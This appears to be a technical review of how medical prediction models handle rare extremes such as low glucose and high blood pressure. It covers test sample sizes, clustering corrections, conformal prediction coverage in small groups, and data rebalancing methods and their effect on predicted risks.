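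This explanation is plausible, but Shrivastava did not test it by training the network on more annotated windows. The random pulses may have hidden weak signals, or the ten features may have left out what distinguished these windows. Some of the 426 windows also show glucose recovering after a low, when a warning would come too late. Shrivastava does not report how the two ordinary networks performed on these windows. If those networks also failed, the spiking design would be a less likely cause.

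### Blood pressure without a cuff

Cuffless devices estimate blood pressure from signals such as the pulse in a fingertip and the electrical activity of the heart. They give systolic pressure, the peak during a heartbeat, and diastolic pressure, the lowest point between beats, in millimetres of mercury (mmHg). *PulseDB* (Wang, Mohseni and colleagues, 2023) contains 5.2 million ten-second recordings from 5,361 patients in intensive care or surgery. Systolic pressure averaged 121 mmHg (SD 22) and diastolic pressure averaged 62 mmHg (SD 13).

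In these patients, low diastolic pressure is common and high diastolic pressure is rare. If the values followed a bell curve, about 44% would be at or below 60 mmHg and about 0.2% at or above 100 mmHg. Which range is rare depends on the patients. A model trained on PulseDB would have very few examples of the high diastolic pressure that a hypertension clinic treats every day.

Several earlier studies removed all diastolic readings below 60 mmHg during data cleaning because they assumed such values were often faulty. In a population like PulseDB's, this would discard nearly half of the recordings. Wang and colleagues instead removed recordings in which the pressure signal did not match the shape of the fingertip pulse, whatever the pressure.

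A narrow spread of pressures can also make a weak model look accurate. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) requires an average error within 5 mmHg of zero and an SD of the errors no larger than 8 mmHg. One study in Wang and colleagues' summary used 1,567 surgical patients whose diastolic pressures had an SD of only 7.4 mmHg, so a model that predicted the average for every patient would have met both limits. The study's actual model did only slightly better, with an error SD of 6.5 mmHg.

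The AAMI standard guards against this by requiring enough extreme values in the test. Wang and colleagues met the requirement with a specially selected test set of 1,340 recordings from 242 people. In this set, 9.4% of diastolic pressures are at or above 100 mmHg and 25.8% are at or below 60. For systolic pressure, 14.6% are at or below 100 and 15.5% are at or above 160. The SD of diastolic pressure is 18.2 mmHg, so a model that always predicted the average would fail. However, a single error figure for the whole set could hide a large error at one end.

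Wang and colleagues summarize 17 recent studies of cuffless blood pressure estimation by their overall errors for systolic and diastolic pressure, with no breakdown by pressure range. For 11 of the studies, they found no mean or standard deviation of the pressures in the data. Without these, a reader cannot tell whether a small error reflects a good model or patients with similar pressures.

Wang and colleagues' own experiment gives indirect evidence about extreme pressures. They trained a network on 2,506 people and tracked its error during training. At first it predicted roughly the average pressure for everyone, which produces the largest errors for patients with extreme pressures. Later, its predictions began to follow the differences between recordings. Its error on new recordings from the same people fell throughout training, but its error on people it had not seen stopped falling within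 the first 20 of 100 passes through the data and then rose. After that point, the network learned only patterns specific to the people in its training data, which could not help it predict extreme pressures in anyone else.

### Other reasons for errors at low glucose

In all of these studies, clinical ranges differ in more than their number of training examples. Treatment, for instance, makes low readings both scarce and harder to predict. In one of the worst errors that Mayo and colleagues show, the linear model wrongly predicted a low within 30 minutes. They suggest that the patient may have eaten in the meantime. People often eat because they feel their glucose dropping, so unrecorded food is likely to cause more errors near the low range than elsewhere. Adding more records that omit food would not solve this, because missing inputs make predictions shrink toward the mean.

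The review by Cinar and colleagues found that many forecasting studies used only past glucose readings. Studies that added data on insulin, meals or physical activity often reported better results, and activity data seemed especially useful for detecting lows. Part of the error in the low range may therefore come from leaving out information that would be available in practice.

Sensor faults can have a similar effect. Pressure on a sensor, such as from sleeping on it, can briefly lower its readings even though blood glucose has not changed. If this turned 1% of normal readings into false lows in a dataset like DiaData, which has 14 normal readings for every low one, about one in seven low readings would be false. A model could not predict these false lows from the person's glucose, insulin or meals, so its error would rise mainly in the low range.

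Sensors also lag behind blood glucose, by 5 to 12 minutes according to the review. If glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL per minute, the sensor reads 10 to 24 mg/dL too high. Most studies treat the sensor reading as the true value, so their tests do not count this error. The reported error for low glucose can therefore be too large because of false lows or too small because of the lag.

Glucose may also change faster around lows, especially after a large insulin dose or during exercise, and fast changes are harder to forecast in any range. Comparing a trained model with an untrained rule on the same readings can partly separate this difficulty from problems in training. If both do worse at low glucose, the range itself is probably harder. The straight-line rule's lead at low glucose in *MetaboNet-Bench* suggests the problem is in training, although the falling trend before many lows favors that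 rule.

Finally, three of the 12 people in OhioT1DM account for just over half of its low readings, so the pooled error for low glucose mainly reflects performance on those three. If their glucose is unusually erratic, the low range will look harder to predict even if the model handles every range equally well. Differences between people can be large. For one participant, the multi-horizon classifier's sensitivity 5–15 minutes before a low rose from 53% to 78% after further training on that person's own data, while the average over all participants rose from 68% to 72%.

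Isolating the effect of scarcity would require training the same model with different numbers of low readings from the same people, then testing every version on the same set of lows. Among these studies, the oversampling by Mayo and colleagues comes closest, but it used copies and blends of existing readings, which add no new measured lows. Their result shows that giving low readings more influence can help, but it doesn't show how much more additional real lows would have helped.

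## How many rare cases a statistical safety claim needs

Suppose that a developer tests a glucose alarm on 1,000 readings, of which 4% are low, and the alarm catches all 40 lows. The observed miss rate is zero, but the true rate could be well above that. If the alarm misses a share p of lows in the long run, and the lows are independent of each other, it has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of catching all n lows in a test. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p that brings this probability down to 5%:

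(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 40 lows, the bound is 3/40, or 7.5%. An alarm that misses 7.5% of lows would still catch all 40 in about 4% of such tests.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They stated the rule for samples of more than 30. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the argument to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that seeing no events does not mean there is no risk.

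To bring the bound down to 1%, the alarm would have to catch about 300 lows without a miss. If 4% of readings are low, a test set needs about 7,500 readings to include that many. Severe lows make up about 1% of readings, so 300 of them would take about 30,000 readings. A single miss raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the developer would then need about 475 lows to support the same claim.

Claims about several groups at once need even more cases. If an alarm catches all 40 lows in each of ten patient groups, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate in any one group is 7.5%. For the bounds to hold in all ten groups at once with 95% confidence, a simple correction replaces 3/n with 5.3/n, which raises each bound to 13%.

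Most alarms miss some lows, and a test with few lows gives only a rough estimate of sensitivity. If an alarm catches 36 of 40 lows, its observed sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 76% to 97%.

### Repeated readings from one episode or person

All of these figures assume independent cases, whereas readings from the same low are nearly copies of each other. In *Improved Low-Glucose Predictive Alerts Based on Sustained Hypoglycemia*, 1.6 million sensor readings include about 35,000 low ones, which came from 6,010 episodes. That is almost six readings per episode, so 40 low readings would represent about seven episodes. If an alarm catches seven independent episodes out of seven, the upper bound on its miss rate is 35%. (The rule of three is too rough for so few cases, so this figure comes from the exact formula.)

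The number of episodes depends on the definition. Namazi and Shakeri count a low only when three consecutive five-minute readings are below 70 mg/dL. By the table of durations in the alerts study, 23% of its episodes lasted less than 15 minutes, so they would probably not qualify. (The study's text has the shares of short and long episodes swapped.)

Low-glucose episodes also cluster within people. In *Electrocardiograpic responses during spontaneous hypoglycaemia in people with type 1 diabetes*, 35 episodes came from eight participants. An alarm that works badly for one of them, perhaps because that person's glucose falls unusually fast, may miss most of that person's lows.

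The design effect is a standard correction for clustering. For clusters of m readings,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0 if readings in the same cluster are no more alike than readings from different clusters, and 1 if all readings within each cluster are identical. The effective sample size is the number of readings divided by the design effect. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains that it is close to the number of readings when the correlation is weak and approaches the number of clusters when the correlation is strong.

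Suppose that 300 low readings come from 50 episodes of six readings each, and that the ICC for whether the alarm misses a reading is 0.8. The design effect is then 5, so the 300 readings are worth about 60 independent ones, and the upper bound on the miss rate after a perfect score is 5% instead of 1%. Lowering the bound to 1% would take 1,500 low readings, or 37,500 readings in total. This correction covers only clustering within episodes. One sensor produces 7,500 five-minute readings in 26 days, but a perfect score on one person's readings is weak evidence of how the alarm would perform for anyone else.

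Developers often don't know the ICC, but they can check how much it affects their results. *Resource allocation under uncertainty and equity constraints in Parkinson's disease care* used 1,813 hospital episodes from records without patient identifiers, so some patients may have appeared more than once. The paper tested assumptions of up to three episodes per patient and an ICC of up to 0.5, and reported the lowest ICC at which each result would lose statistical significance. When identifiers are available, developers can use them directly in the analysis. Genders, Spronk and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for calculating sensitivity and specificity of clustered data*, advise researchers with several observations per patient to examine the correlation and account for it.

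### Sample sizes for calibration

Checking predicted risks takes more events than a rough check of sensitivity. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) describe two rules of thumb in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*. A validation study should have at least 100 events and 100 non-events to estimate the ROC-AUC and the calibration slope, which measures how closely observed outcomes follow predicted ones. It should have at least 200 of each to draw a calibration curve. If 4% of cases are low, the first rule requires 2,500 independent cases and the second requires 5,000.

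Riley and colleagues regard such rules as only a starting point, because precision also depends on how the predicted risks are spread. They simulated 100 validation studies, each with 100 patients and about 43 events, in which a model for predicting deterioration in covid-19 patients was perfectly calibrated. Yet among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed risk ranged from 0 to about 30% across the studies.

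A calculation for a specific model can require much more data. *Predicting hypotension, syncope, and fracture risk in patients indicated for antihypertensive treatment* includes a model that predicts fainting in people who may need drugs for high blood pressure. The researchers calculated that they needed about 8,000 people and at least 400 events to estimate the model's calibration slope with a confidence interval 0.2 wide.

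### The mix of cases in the test set

When lows are scarce, a developer may build a test set with equal numbers of low and other cases. This gives a more precise estimate of sensitivity for the same total number of cases. It leaves sensitivity and specificity (the share of non-events for which the alarm stays silent) unchanged on average, provided that the cases of each kind are typical. But it greatly inflates the positive predictive value, as a formula in terms of odds makes clear:

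odds that an alarm is right = [sensitivity / (1 − specificity)] × odds of a low

For the hypothetical alarm described earlier, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the factor in brackets is 0.90/0.05 = 18. In a balanced test set, the odds of a low are 1 to 1, so the odds that an alarm is right are 18 to 1, a probability of 95%. If only 4% of cases are low in use, the odds of a low are 1 to 24, and the odds that an alarm is right fall to 18 to 24, a probability of 43%. Results from case-control tests, like those of the commercial blood-pressure alarm, need this conversion to show what share of alarms will be false in use.

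The formula can also reveal inconsistent results. *Development and validation of an AI-driven blood glucose prediction system for pilots* reports a sensitivity of 92.5%, a specificity of 89.7% and a positive predictive value of 78.4%, with low glucose at 4.2% of test time points. With that sensitivity, specificity and frequency of lows, the positive predictive value would be 28%. A value of 78.4% would require lows to make up about 29% of cases, so the reported value may come from a different mix of cases.

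The test data for the pilots' system contained nine low episodes. Every prediction for a low reading fell in the most accurate zone of a standard error chart. But even if the nine episodes were independent, a perfect result would be compatible with failure in up to 28% of episodes.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction puts an interval around each prediction and guarantees how often the interval will contain the true value. That share is the coverage. Wen, Ahmad and Schniter (2024), in *Task-Driven Uncertainty Quantification in Inverse Problems via Conformal Prediction*, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction, which works with any trained model:

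1. Set aside n calibration cases that the model did not see in training.
2. Score the model's error on each one, usually as the absolute difference between the predicted and true values.
3. Choose the share of misses to allow, α, and find the k-th smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
4. For each new case, add and subtract that error from the prediction to get the interval.

With 999 calibration cases and α = 10%, k is 900. If the 900th smallest error is 35 mg/dL, a prediction of 100 mg/dL gets an interval from 65 to 135 mg/dL.

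The guarantee comes from ranking the errors by size. If the new case comes from the same population as the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 900 smallest, in which case the interval contains the true value. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, but the intervals are then wider.

It does require the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested five models for chronic kidney disease with a coverage target of 90%. On test cases from the original dataset, four models met the target and the fifth reached 80%. On records from a different source, coverage was between 21% and 25% for all five. A glucose model calibrated on adults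 could fail in the same way on young children.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee applies only to the average over all cases. Kaur, Jordan and Alaa (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores*, give the example of a disease that is easy to diagnose in 90% of cases and hard in 10%. A method could achieve 90% coverage by being right about every easy case and wrong about every hard one.

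The gap can be just as large for low glucose. If low readings make up 4% of cases and none of their intervals contains the true value, overall coverage is still 90% if 93.75% of the other intervals do, because 0.96 × 93.75% = 90%. In general, if a range holds a share π of cases and the overall miss rate is α, coverage within the range could be as low as 1 − α/π, or zero if π is smaller than α. Overall coverage of 90% therefore guarantees at least 73% coverage for high glucose, which makes up 37% of readings, but guarantees no minimum for low glucose. Guaranteeing 90% coverage of lows from the overall figure alone would require that figure to be 99.6%.

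### Calibrating each group separately

Mondrian conformal prediction fixes this by running the procedure separately in each group, using only that group's calibration errors. It guarantees coverage within every group, but each group needs enough cases of its own. For 95% coverage, k is (n + 1) × 0.95 rounded up, which exceeds n when a group has fewer than 19 cases. The k-th smallest error then doesn't exist, and the only interval with the full guarantee is infinitely wide. The minimum is nine cases for 90% coverage and 99 for 99%.

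A group that just meets the minimum can still get poor intervals, because the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn, and patients get intervals from only one of them. With 19 cases and a target of 95%, the interval uses the largest of the 19 errors, so by the rule of three the miss rate could be as high as about 3/19, or 16%. To be 95% confident that a group's coverage is at least 95%, a developer using the largest error needs at least 59 independent cases.

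Dividing patients into ever smaller groups would not give each individual a guarantee. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) cites several proofs that no method can achieve exact coverage for every input without strong assumptions about the data. Two patients rarely have exactly the same history, so a new patient's history will rarely appear in the calibration set. When it doesn't, the data alone put no limit on the error for that patient, as with extrapolation.

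### An audit of Alzheimer's forecasts

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined these problems in patient data in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*. They used two forecasters to predict biomarkers of Alzheimer's disease 12, 24 and 48 months after a patient's first visit. Their main dataset had 400 people and a second had 658. For each of nine attributes, such as age or symptom severity, they measured coverage in one group. For every attribute except sex, this was the group at highest risk. A visit counted as covered only if every biomarker fell within its interval.

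The table gives results from the main dataset for one forecaster and a target of 90%. APOE4 is a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's.

| Group | Test visits | One interval rule for everyone | Separate calibration | Repaired method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe symptoms | 40 | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.0% |
| Two copies of APOE4 | 45 | 86.7% | 55.6% | 91.1% |
| Alzheimer's diagnosis | 55 | 89.1% | 70.9% | 90.9% |
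| Aged 80 or over | 103 | 85.4% | 89.3% | 93.2% |
| Men | 277 | 90.6% | 92.4% | 91.0% |

Zhong and colleagues trace the shortfalls to two mechanisms. The first is rarity, which affects separate calibration. Each round of testing had about 73 patients for calibration, so some groups had only a handful of cases. When a group was too small, the researchers used its largest error instead of an infinite interval. This substitution limits expected coverage to n/(n + 1) for a group with n calibration cases, or 83% for a group of five. Across 1,346 groups, observed coverage differed from the theoretical value by an average of only 0.2 percentage points.

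The second mechanism, which they call tail-heaviness, is that large errors are more common in some groups than in the population, so intervals that suit the population are too narrow for those groups. More data with the same mix of groups cannot fix this, because it only makes the estimate of the population-wide width more precise. Among the larger groups, coverage fell as a group's own error limit rose relative to the population's, with a correlation of −0.83.

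Rarity does more harm at a 95% target, which needs more cases, while tail-heaviness did more harm at 90%, where the shared intervals are narrower.

The paper's headline result is that coverage fell short in 57 of 68 combinations of group, forecaster and target. The abstract attributes all 57 to the shared intervals, but the body reports failure rates of 44% for the shared intervals and 71% for separate calibration. The 57 may therefore be the combinations in which at least one of the two methods fell short.

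Individual rows of the table are also uncertain. The 82.5% for patients with severe symptoms is 33 of 40 visits, and its 95% confidence interval would be about 67% to 93% even if every visit came from a different patient. The pattern across groups is stronger evidence. With shared intervals, coverage for groups with high genetic risk or severe disease was on average 6.1 percentage points below target (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.9). For demographic groups, the average shortfall was zero, although coverage for people aged 80 or over was about 5 points below target.

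Zhong and colleagues repair this in three steps. They first calibrate each group separately, so that its intervals have the width it needs. They then pool calibration errors from all the other rounds of testing, using only forecasters that had not trained on the patient in question, which raises the typical number of calibration visits per group and forecast horizon from about 17 to 78. Finally, they allow no group to have narrower intervals than the population as a whole. For patients with severe symptoms, coverage at the 95% target rose from 72.5% with separate calibration alone to 95%. At the 90% target, these patients' intervals became about twice as wide as those from shared calibration. That width reflects the real uncertainty for this group but may be too wide to guide treatment.

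Pooling also weakens the formal guarantee. At a 90% target, the guaranteed overall coverage is slightly less than 80%, although actual coverage was close to 90%. The target was still hard to reach in groups that combined two risks. People who carried APOE4 and had severe symptoms had about 12 calibration visits even after pooling, and coverage for this group was only 91% at the 95% target.

### Grouping by true outcome or by input

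The groups in the audit depend on facts that a doctor knows when making the forecast, but nobody knows yet whether future glucose will be low. A developer could still guarantee that the intervals are right for 90% of a group defined either by input, for example people whose last reading was below 80, or by true outcome, meaning people who actually go low.

Guaranteed coverage at every input does not imply the same coverage at every true value. In the earlier bell-curve example, the best model predicts 70 on average for patients whose true glucose is 50, and a 90% interval extends about 37 mg/dL on each side of the prediction. These intervals contain the true value 90% of the time at every possible reading, but only 80% of the time for patients whose true glucose is 50. Nearly all the misses for these patients are intervals that lie entirely above the true value, which would hide a low.

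To guarantee coverage by outcome, the method calculates a separate error limit from past cases in each true range. For a new case, it checks every possible glucose value and keeps those whose distance from the prediction is within the limit for the range they fall in, so it doesn't need to know the patient's true range. In the bell-curve example, the limit for low values would be about 46 mg/dL instead of 37. The share of patients whose interval includes a low value would rise from about 17% to 22%, so more people who are not going low would get a warning.

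This guarantee also depends on having enough lows for calibration, which has led researchers to look for weaker targets:

- *Conformal Prediction with Macro-Coverage Guarantees* (2026) proposes a guarantee for the average of the coverages in each class, as a more practical goal when classes are very unequal in size. Low glucose would count as much as normal glucose, but with three ranges, an average of 90% could still mean 70% for lows and 100% for the other two.
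- *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) sorts classes into common and rare and compares coverage between these two groups, so each rare class borrows cases from the others.
- *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Tail-Specific Guarantees* (2026) sets separate limits on how often the true value may fall below the interval and above it. A glucose model could allow 2% of the first kind and 8% of the second. But if all the values below the interval were lows, 2% of all cases would be half of the lows.

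### Searching for gaps in coverage

A developer who checks coverage only in groups chosen in advance may overlook a group nobody thought of. Common measures compare coverage across clusters of similar patients or search for the slice of data with the worst coverage. Braun and colleagues found that comparing clusters requires many cases in each one, while searching for the worst slice tends to exaggerate problems when test data are scarce, because some slice will look bad by chance.

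They instead train a second model to predict which intervals will miss the true value. If coverage is 90% for every input, no model can do better than giving each interval a 90% chance of containing the true value. If the second model does better on cases outside its training data, coverage must vary with the input. The size of its advantage gives a lower limit on how much coverage varies, so a small advantage doesn't prove that coverage is even. The training data may have included too few misses in a rare range for the second model to learn the pattern.

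In *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a similar model to estimate coverage for each case, then average its distance from the target. This average can hide a failure in a rare range. With a 90% target, the average distance is 7.2 percentage points if coverage is zero for the 4% of cases that are low and 93.75% for the rest. It is also 7.2 points if coverage is 97.2% for half the cases and 82.8% for the other half, which is far less dangerous. Zhou and colleagues therefore also report the average shortfall among cases with too little coverage, which is 90 points in the first situation and 7.2 in the second.

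Both diagnostics detect differences between inputs. They would show no problem in the bell-curve example, because coverage is 90% at every reading. A developer would have to sort test cases by true glucose and count how many are covered to discover that coverage is only 80% for patients whose true value is 50. Estimating 90% coverage of low-glucose cases to within 3 percentage points requires about 385 independent low-glucose cases, or roughly 9,600 independent cases overall if 4% are low.

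## Experiments that rebalance the training data

A developer who can't collect more low readings can use rebalancing to make the existing ones count for more during training. Resampling changes how often each example appears in the training data, while reweighting changes how much each example's error counts. In the 2019 tests on OhioT1DM, networks trained with oversampling had the lowest errors below 70 mg/dL. Researchers have since found similar gains in much larger datasets, though errors in common ranges usually increased. When the model predicts a risk instead of a value, rebalancing also inflates the predicted risk.

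### Resampling and synthetic cases

Resampling is easiest to follow for a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose that 100 of 2,000 patients had a low and 1,900 did not. There are three common methods:

- Random undersampling keeps the 100 patients with a low and a random 100 of the others.
- Random oversampling draws repeatedly from the 100 patients with a low until there are 1,900 cases, so each patient appears about 19 times.
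- SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) creates new cases. For each patient with a low, it finds a few of the most similar patients who also had one, often five. It then places new cases at random points on the lines between the patient and these neighbors.

Undersampling discards 90% of the patients in this example. With oversampling, a flexible model may memorize the copies. SMOTE gives more variety, but it assumes that a patient halfway between two patients with lows would also have had a low.

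*Photoplethysmography-based non-invasive blood pressure monitoring via ensemble model and imbalanced dataset processing* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the larger gains from SMOTE. The study trained and tested a model to recognize possible hypertension from 549 short recordings of the fingertip pulse, 19.7% of which were labeled positive. Without rebalancing, the model found 9 of the 23 positive recordings in the test set and raised 5 false alarms. With SMOTE and three neighbors, it found 20 and raised 6 false alarms. With undersampling, it found 18 but raised 36 false alarms. With SMOTE and ten neighbors, it found only 16 and raised 19 false alarms. Liu and colleagues suggest that SMOTE had begun to interpolate between distant cases, across regions where pressure is normal.

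This evidence is weak for several reasons. There were only 23 positive test cases, and the choice of three neighbors was based on the test results. The database holds three recordings per person, and Liu and colleagues do not say whether they kept each person's recordings together when they split the data. If they did not, SMOTE may have created synthetic examples close to the recordings of people who were also in the test set. The labels are also puzzling, because nearly half of the recordings should meet the stated definition of a systolic pressure above 130 mmHg or a diastolic pressure above 80, given that systolic pressure averaged 129 with an SD of 21.

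### Reweighting, smoothing and matching distributions

The simplest form of reweighting divides each example's error by the frequency of its outcome. This works poorly on a continuous scale because exact values can be rare or missing by chance. A dataset might have twenty potassium values of 6.8 and only one of 6.9, although the two values indicate almost the same condition. Label distribution smoothing (LDS) therefore averages the counts over neighboring values before setting the weights.

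Feature distribution smoothing (FDS) does something similar with a neural network's features, the numbers it calculates from its input on the way to a prediction. FDS shares the average and spread of these features between neighboring outcome intervals, so the values for an interval with few examples also draw on data from the intervals beside it. Lim, Lee and colleagues propose PRIME, which instead spaces reference points called proxies evenly among the features, in the order of the outcomes, and trains the network to place each example near the proxy for its outcome. Matching examples to proxies resembles classification, so developers can also apply rebalancing methods designed for classes. Lim and colleagues report the best results to date on four benchmark datasets.

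Balanced MSE trains a model as if all outcomes were equally common, which requires the frequency of every outcome in the training data. Ren and colleagues offer two ways to supply these frequencies. One describes them as a mixture of bell curves, which gives an exact formula for the loss. The other treats the outcomes in each training batch as a sample of the whole dataset, so the developer does not need to estimate the frequencies in advance.

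Nie, Tang and Hong (2024), in *Dist Loss*, compare the predictions with the outcomes as a group as well as one by one:

1. Estimate how often each outcome occurs in the training data.
2. For a batch of examples, write an ordered list of the same length that contains each outcome in its usual proportion.
3. Sort the model's predictions for the batch.
4. Compare the two lists position by position, and add the mismatch to the ordinary prediction errors.

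If the expected list is 3.2, 4.0, 4.2 and 6.1 and the sorted predictions are 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.4, the mismatch is largest at the two ends, so training pushes the lowest prediction down and the highest prediction up.

A calibrated model's predictions should vary less than the outcomes do, so this method makes the model somewhat less calibrated by design. In the earlier bell-curve example, the best predictions have an SD of about 45 mg/dL, compared with 50 mg/dL for true glucose. Stretching them to an SD of 50 mg/dL would lower the average prediction for patients whose true glucose is 50 mg/dL from 70 to 61 mg/dL. The RMSE over all patients would rise only from 22.4 to 23.0 mg/dL.

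### The potassium benchmark

Very low or very high blood potassium changes the heart's electrical signal and can stop the heart. Nie and colleagues built a benchmark of 375,745 single-lead electrocardiograms (ECGs), each paired with a potassium measurement. The training data have the usual imbalance, but the 5,098 test cases cover the potassium scale much more evenly. A potassium value counts as common if it has more than half as many training examples as the most frequent value, and as rare if it has fewer than 15% as many. Most abnormal values (3.5 millimoles per litre (mmol/L) or lower, or 5.5 mmol/L or higher) are rare by this definition.

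The table shows the average absolute error in mmol/L.

| Training method | Common values | Intermediate values | Rare values | Whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rebalancing | 0.274 | 0.685 | 1.771 | 1.235 |
| FDS | 0.317 | 0.681 | 1.737 | 1.223 |
| LDS | 0.368 | 0.638 | 1.510 | 1.092 |
| Balanced MSE | 0.606 | 0.727 | 1.417 | 1.106 |
| Dist Loss | 0.606 | 0.674 | 1.329 | 1.044 |

Every method that reduced the error on rare values increased it on common ones. Dist Loss reduced the rare-value error by 25% and more than doubled the common-value error. It reduced the rare-value error more than Balanced MSE did, with the same increase in common-value error. LDS achieved about 60% of Dist Loss's reduction in rare-value error, with less than 30% of its increase in common-value error.

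Nie and colleagues conclude that their method, Dist Loss, reduces error in rare ranges without raising overall error, but the overall result depends on how many test cases have rare values. The averages in the table imply that about 59% do. In a hospital where 95% of patients had common values and 5% had rare ones, Dist Loss would raise the average error from 0.35 to 0.64 mmol/L. Leaving intermediate values aside, Dist Loss lowers the average error only if at least 43% of patients have rare values.

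The remaining error of 1.3 mmol/L is also large enough that a dangerous potassium of 6.5 could still appear as a normal 5.2. Nie and colleagues note that a single lead carries limited information about potassium and that this worsens shrinkage toward the mean. Their results on photographs fit this explanation. When they used Dist Loss to estimate age from faces in two datasets, the common-range error rose by 3% and 15%, while the rare-range error fell by 16% and 29%, respectively. A face probably contains more information about age than one ECG lead does about potassium, so rebalancing can reduce the rare-range error with less increase in the common-range error.

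Part of the gain may come from rescaling the predictions. For both Balanced MSE and Dist Loss, Nie and colleagues retrained only the last layer of the ordinary network, so it learned no new ECG features. Their tests also can't isolate the effect of matching distributions, because every version of Dist Loss gave extra weight to rare values. When Dist Loss used weighted absolute errors instead of weighted squared errors, the rare-value error was 1.467 and the common-value error was 0.458.

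### FedGlu's loss for glucose extremes

Dave and colleagues designed a loss specifically for glucose, which they call the Hypo-Hyper or HH loss. For a true value y and a prediction ŷ, it is:

- (y − ŷ)² if y is from 70 to 180 mg/dL
- (y − ŷ)² + α × |y − ŷ| × (y − 125)² if y is below 70
- (y − ŷ)² + (1 − α) × |y − ŷ| × (y − 125)² if y is above 180

The penalty grows as glucose moves away from 125, the middle of the target range. The setting α divides the extra penalty between low and high readings. When Dave and colleagues trained one model on all patients, they chose α = 1, which puts all of the extra penalty on low readings.

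An error of 10 mg/dL gives an HH loss of 100 when the true value is 100 mg/dL, but almost 40,000 when the true value is 62 mg/dL. If a patient has a 1% chance of falling to 62 mg/dL and will otherwise stay well above that, the prediction that minimizes the HH loss is about 20 mg/dL lower than the average of the other outcomes. A model trained with this loss therefore predicts low values partly because the penalty for missing one is so large.

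On data from 113 patients at Texas Children's Hospital, the HH loss reduced the RMSE for low readings by 52% compared with ordinary squared error. On OhioT1DM, it reduced this error by 41%, to 15.1 mg/dL. The error on high readings stayed about the same, as expected with α = 1, and the overall RMSE rose somewhat.

Dave and colleagues also counted predictions that would dangerously miss a low or high glucose level, or mistake one for the other. They compared three ways of using the hospital's data. In federated learning, each patient's device trains the model on its own data and shares only the model's parameters. FedGlu is trained this way, and each device then uses the HH loss to adjust the model to its own patient.

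| Training data | Dangerous misses with squared error | Dangerous misses with HH loss |
|---|---|---|
| Each patient's own data | 2.39% | 1.18% |
| Federated | 2.53% | 0.74% (FedGlu) |
| All patients' data in one place | 2.07% | 0.51% |

Pooling all the data more than halved the misses with the HH loss but helped only slightly with squared error. This suggests that data from more patients help most at the extremes when the loss gives those readings enough weight. FedGlu predicted lows better than a patient's own model for 105 of 125 patients across the two datasets, but better than the pooled model for only 21.

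The increase in false alarms is less clear. Dave and colleagues report that predictions leading to unnecessary treatment rose only from 0.09% to 0.13% for the pooled model. These figures come from the Clarke error grid, a standard chart that sorts predictions by their likely effect on treatment. A prediction of 65 for a true value of 100 counts as harmless on the grid, although it would set off a low-glucose alarm. The HH loss makes this kind of error more likely, so false alarms need to be counted separately.

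### What rebalancing does to predicted risks

Resampling changes a predicted risk in a predictable way. If events make up a share π of real cases and a share s of the resampled training data, a well-fitted model's odds are

model odds = true odds × [s / (1 − s)] / [π / (1 − π)]

Raising lows from 4% of real cases to 50% of the training data multiplies the predicted odds of a low by 1 / (4/96) = 24. For a patient with a true risk of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, the model reports odds of 24 to 9, which is a risk of 73%. All patients' odds rise by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same.

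In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) tested rebalancing with logistic regression, a standard risk prediction model. They simulated 24 combinations of training set size, number of predictors and event rate, and repeated each 2,000 times. Undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE did not systematically improve the ROC-AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. Undersampling often lowered it. When only 1% of 2,500 patients had an event, undersampling left about 50 patients for training.

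All three methods greatly inflated the predicted risks. The calibration intercept, which is the correction that predictions need on the log-odds scale, should be zero. After rebalancing, its median was −4.5 or lower at an event rate of 1% and −2.1 or lower at 10%. The odds formula gives −4.6 and −2.2.

They found the same pattern in 3,369 women with a tumor on or near an ovary, 20% of whom had cancer. Every model had a ROC-AUC of 0.79 to 0.80, but those trained on rebalanced data overestimated the risk of cancer. If doctors referred women for specialist surgery at a predicted risk of 30% or more, these models would do more harm than good by the study's measure, which weighs cancers found against unnecessary referrals.

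### Results for machine-learning models

Models more flexible than logistic regression might benefit more from rebalancing. Baj, Gandin and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Comparison of discrimination and calibration performance of ECG-based machine learning models*, using 207,521 ECGs from 92,465 people. They predicted who would develop atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, within five years, which happened after 12.5% of the ECGs. They compared logistic regression, a neural network and a model built from many decision trees, and used undersampling to raise the share of events in the training data in steps up to 50%.

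None of the models ranked patients better after undersampling. The network's ROC-AUC fell from about 0.795 to 0.777, probably because balancing the classes discards three-quarters of the ECGs. Without rebalancing, the network improved with more data, from a ROC-AUC of 0.75 with 10,000 ECGs to 0.80 with 150,000. Undersampling also increased the average gap between predicted and observed risk from 1.4 to 17 percentage points for the network, and to about 30 points for the other two.

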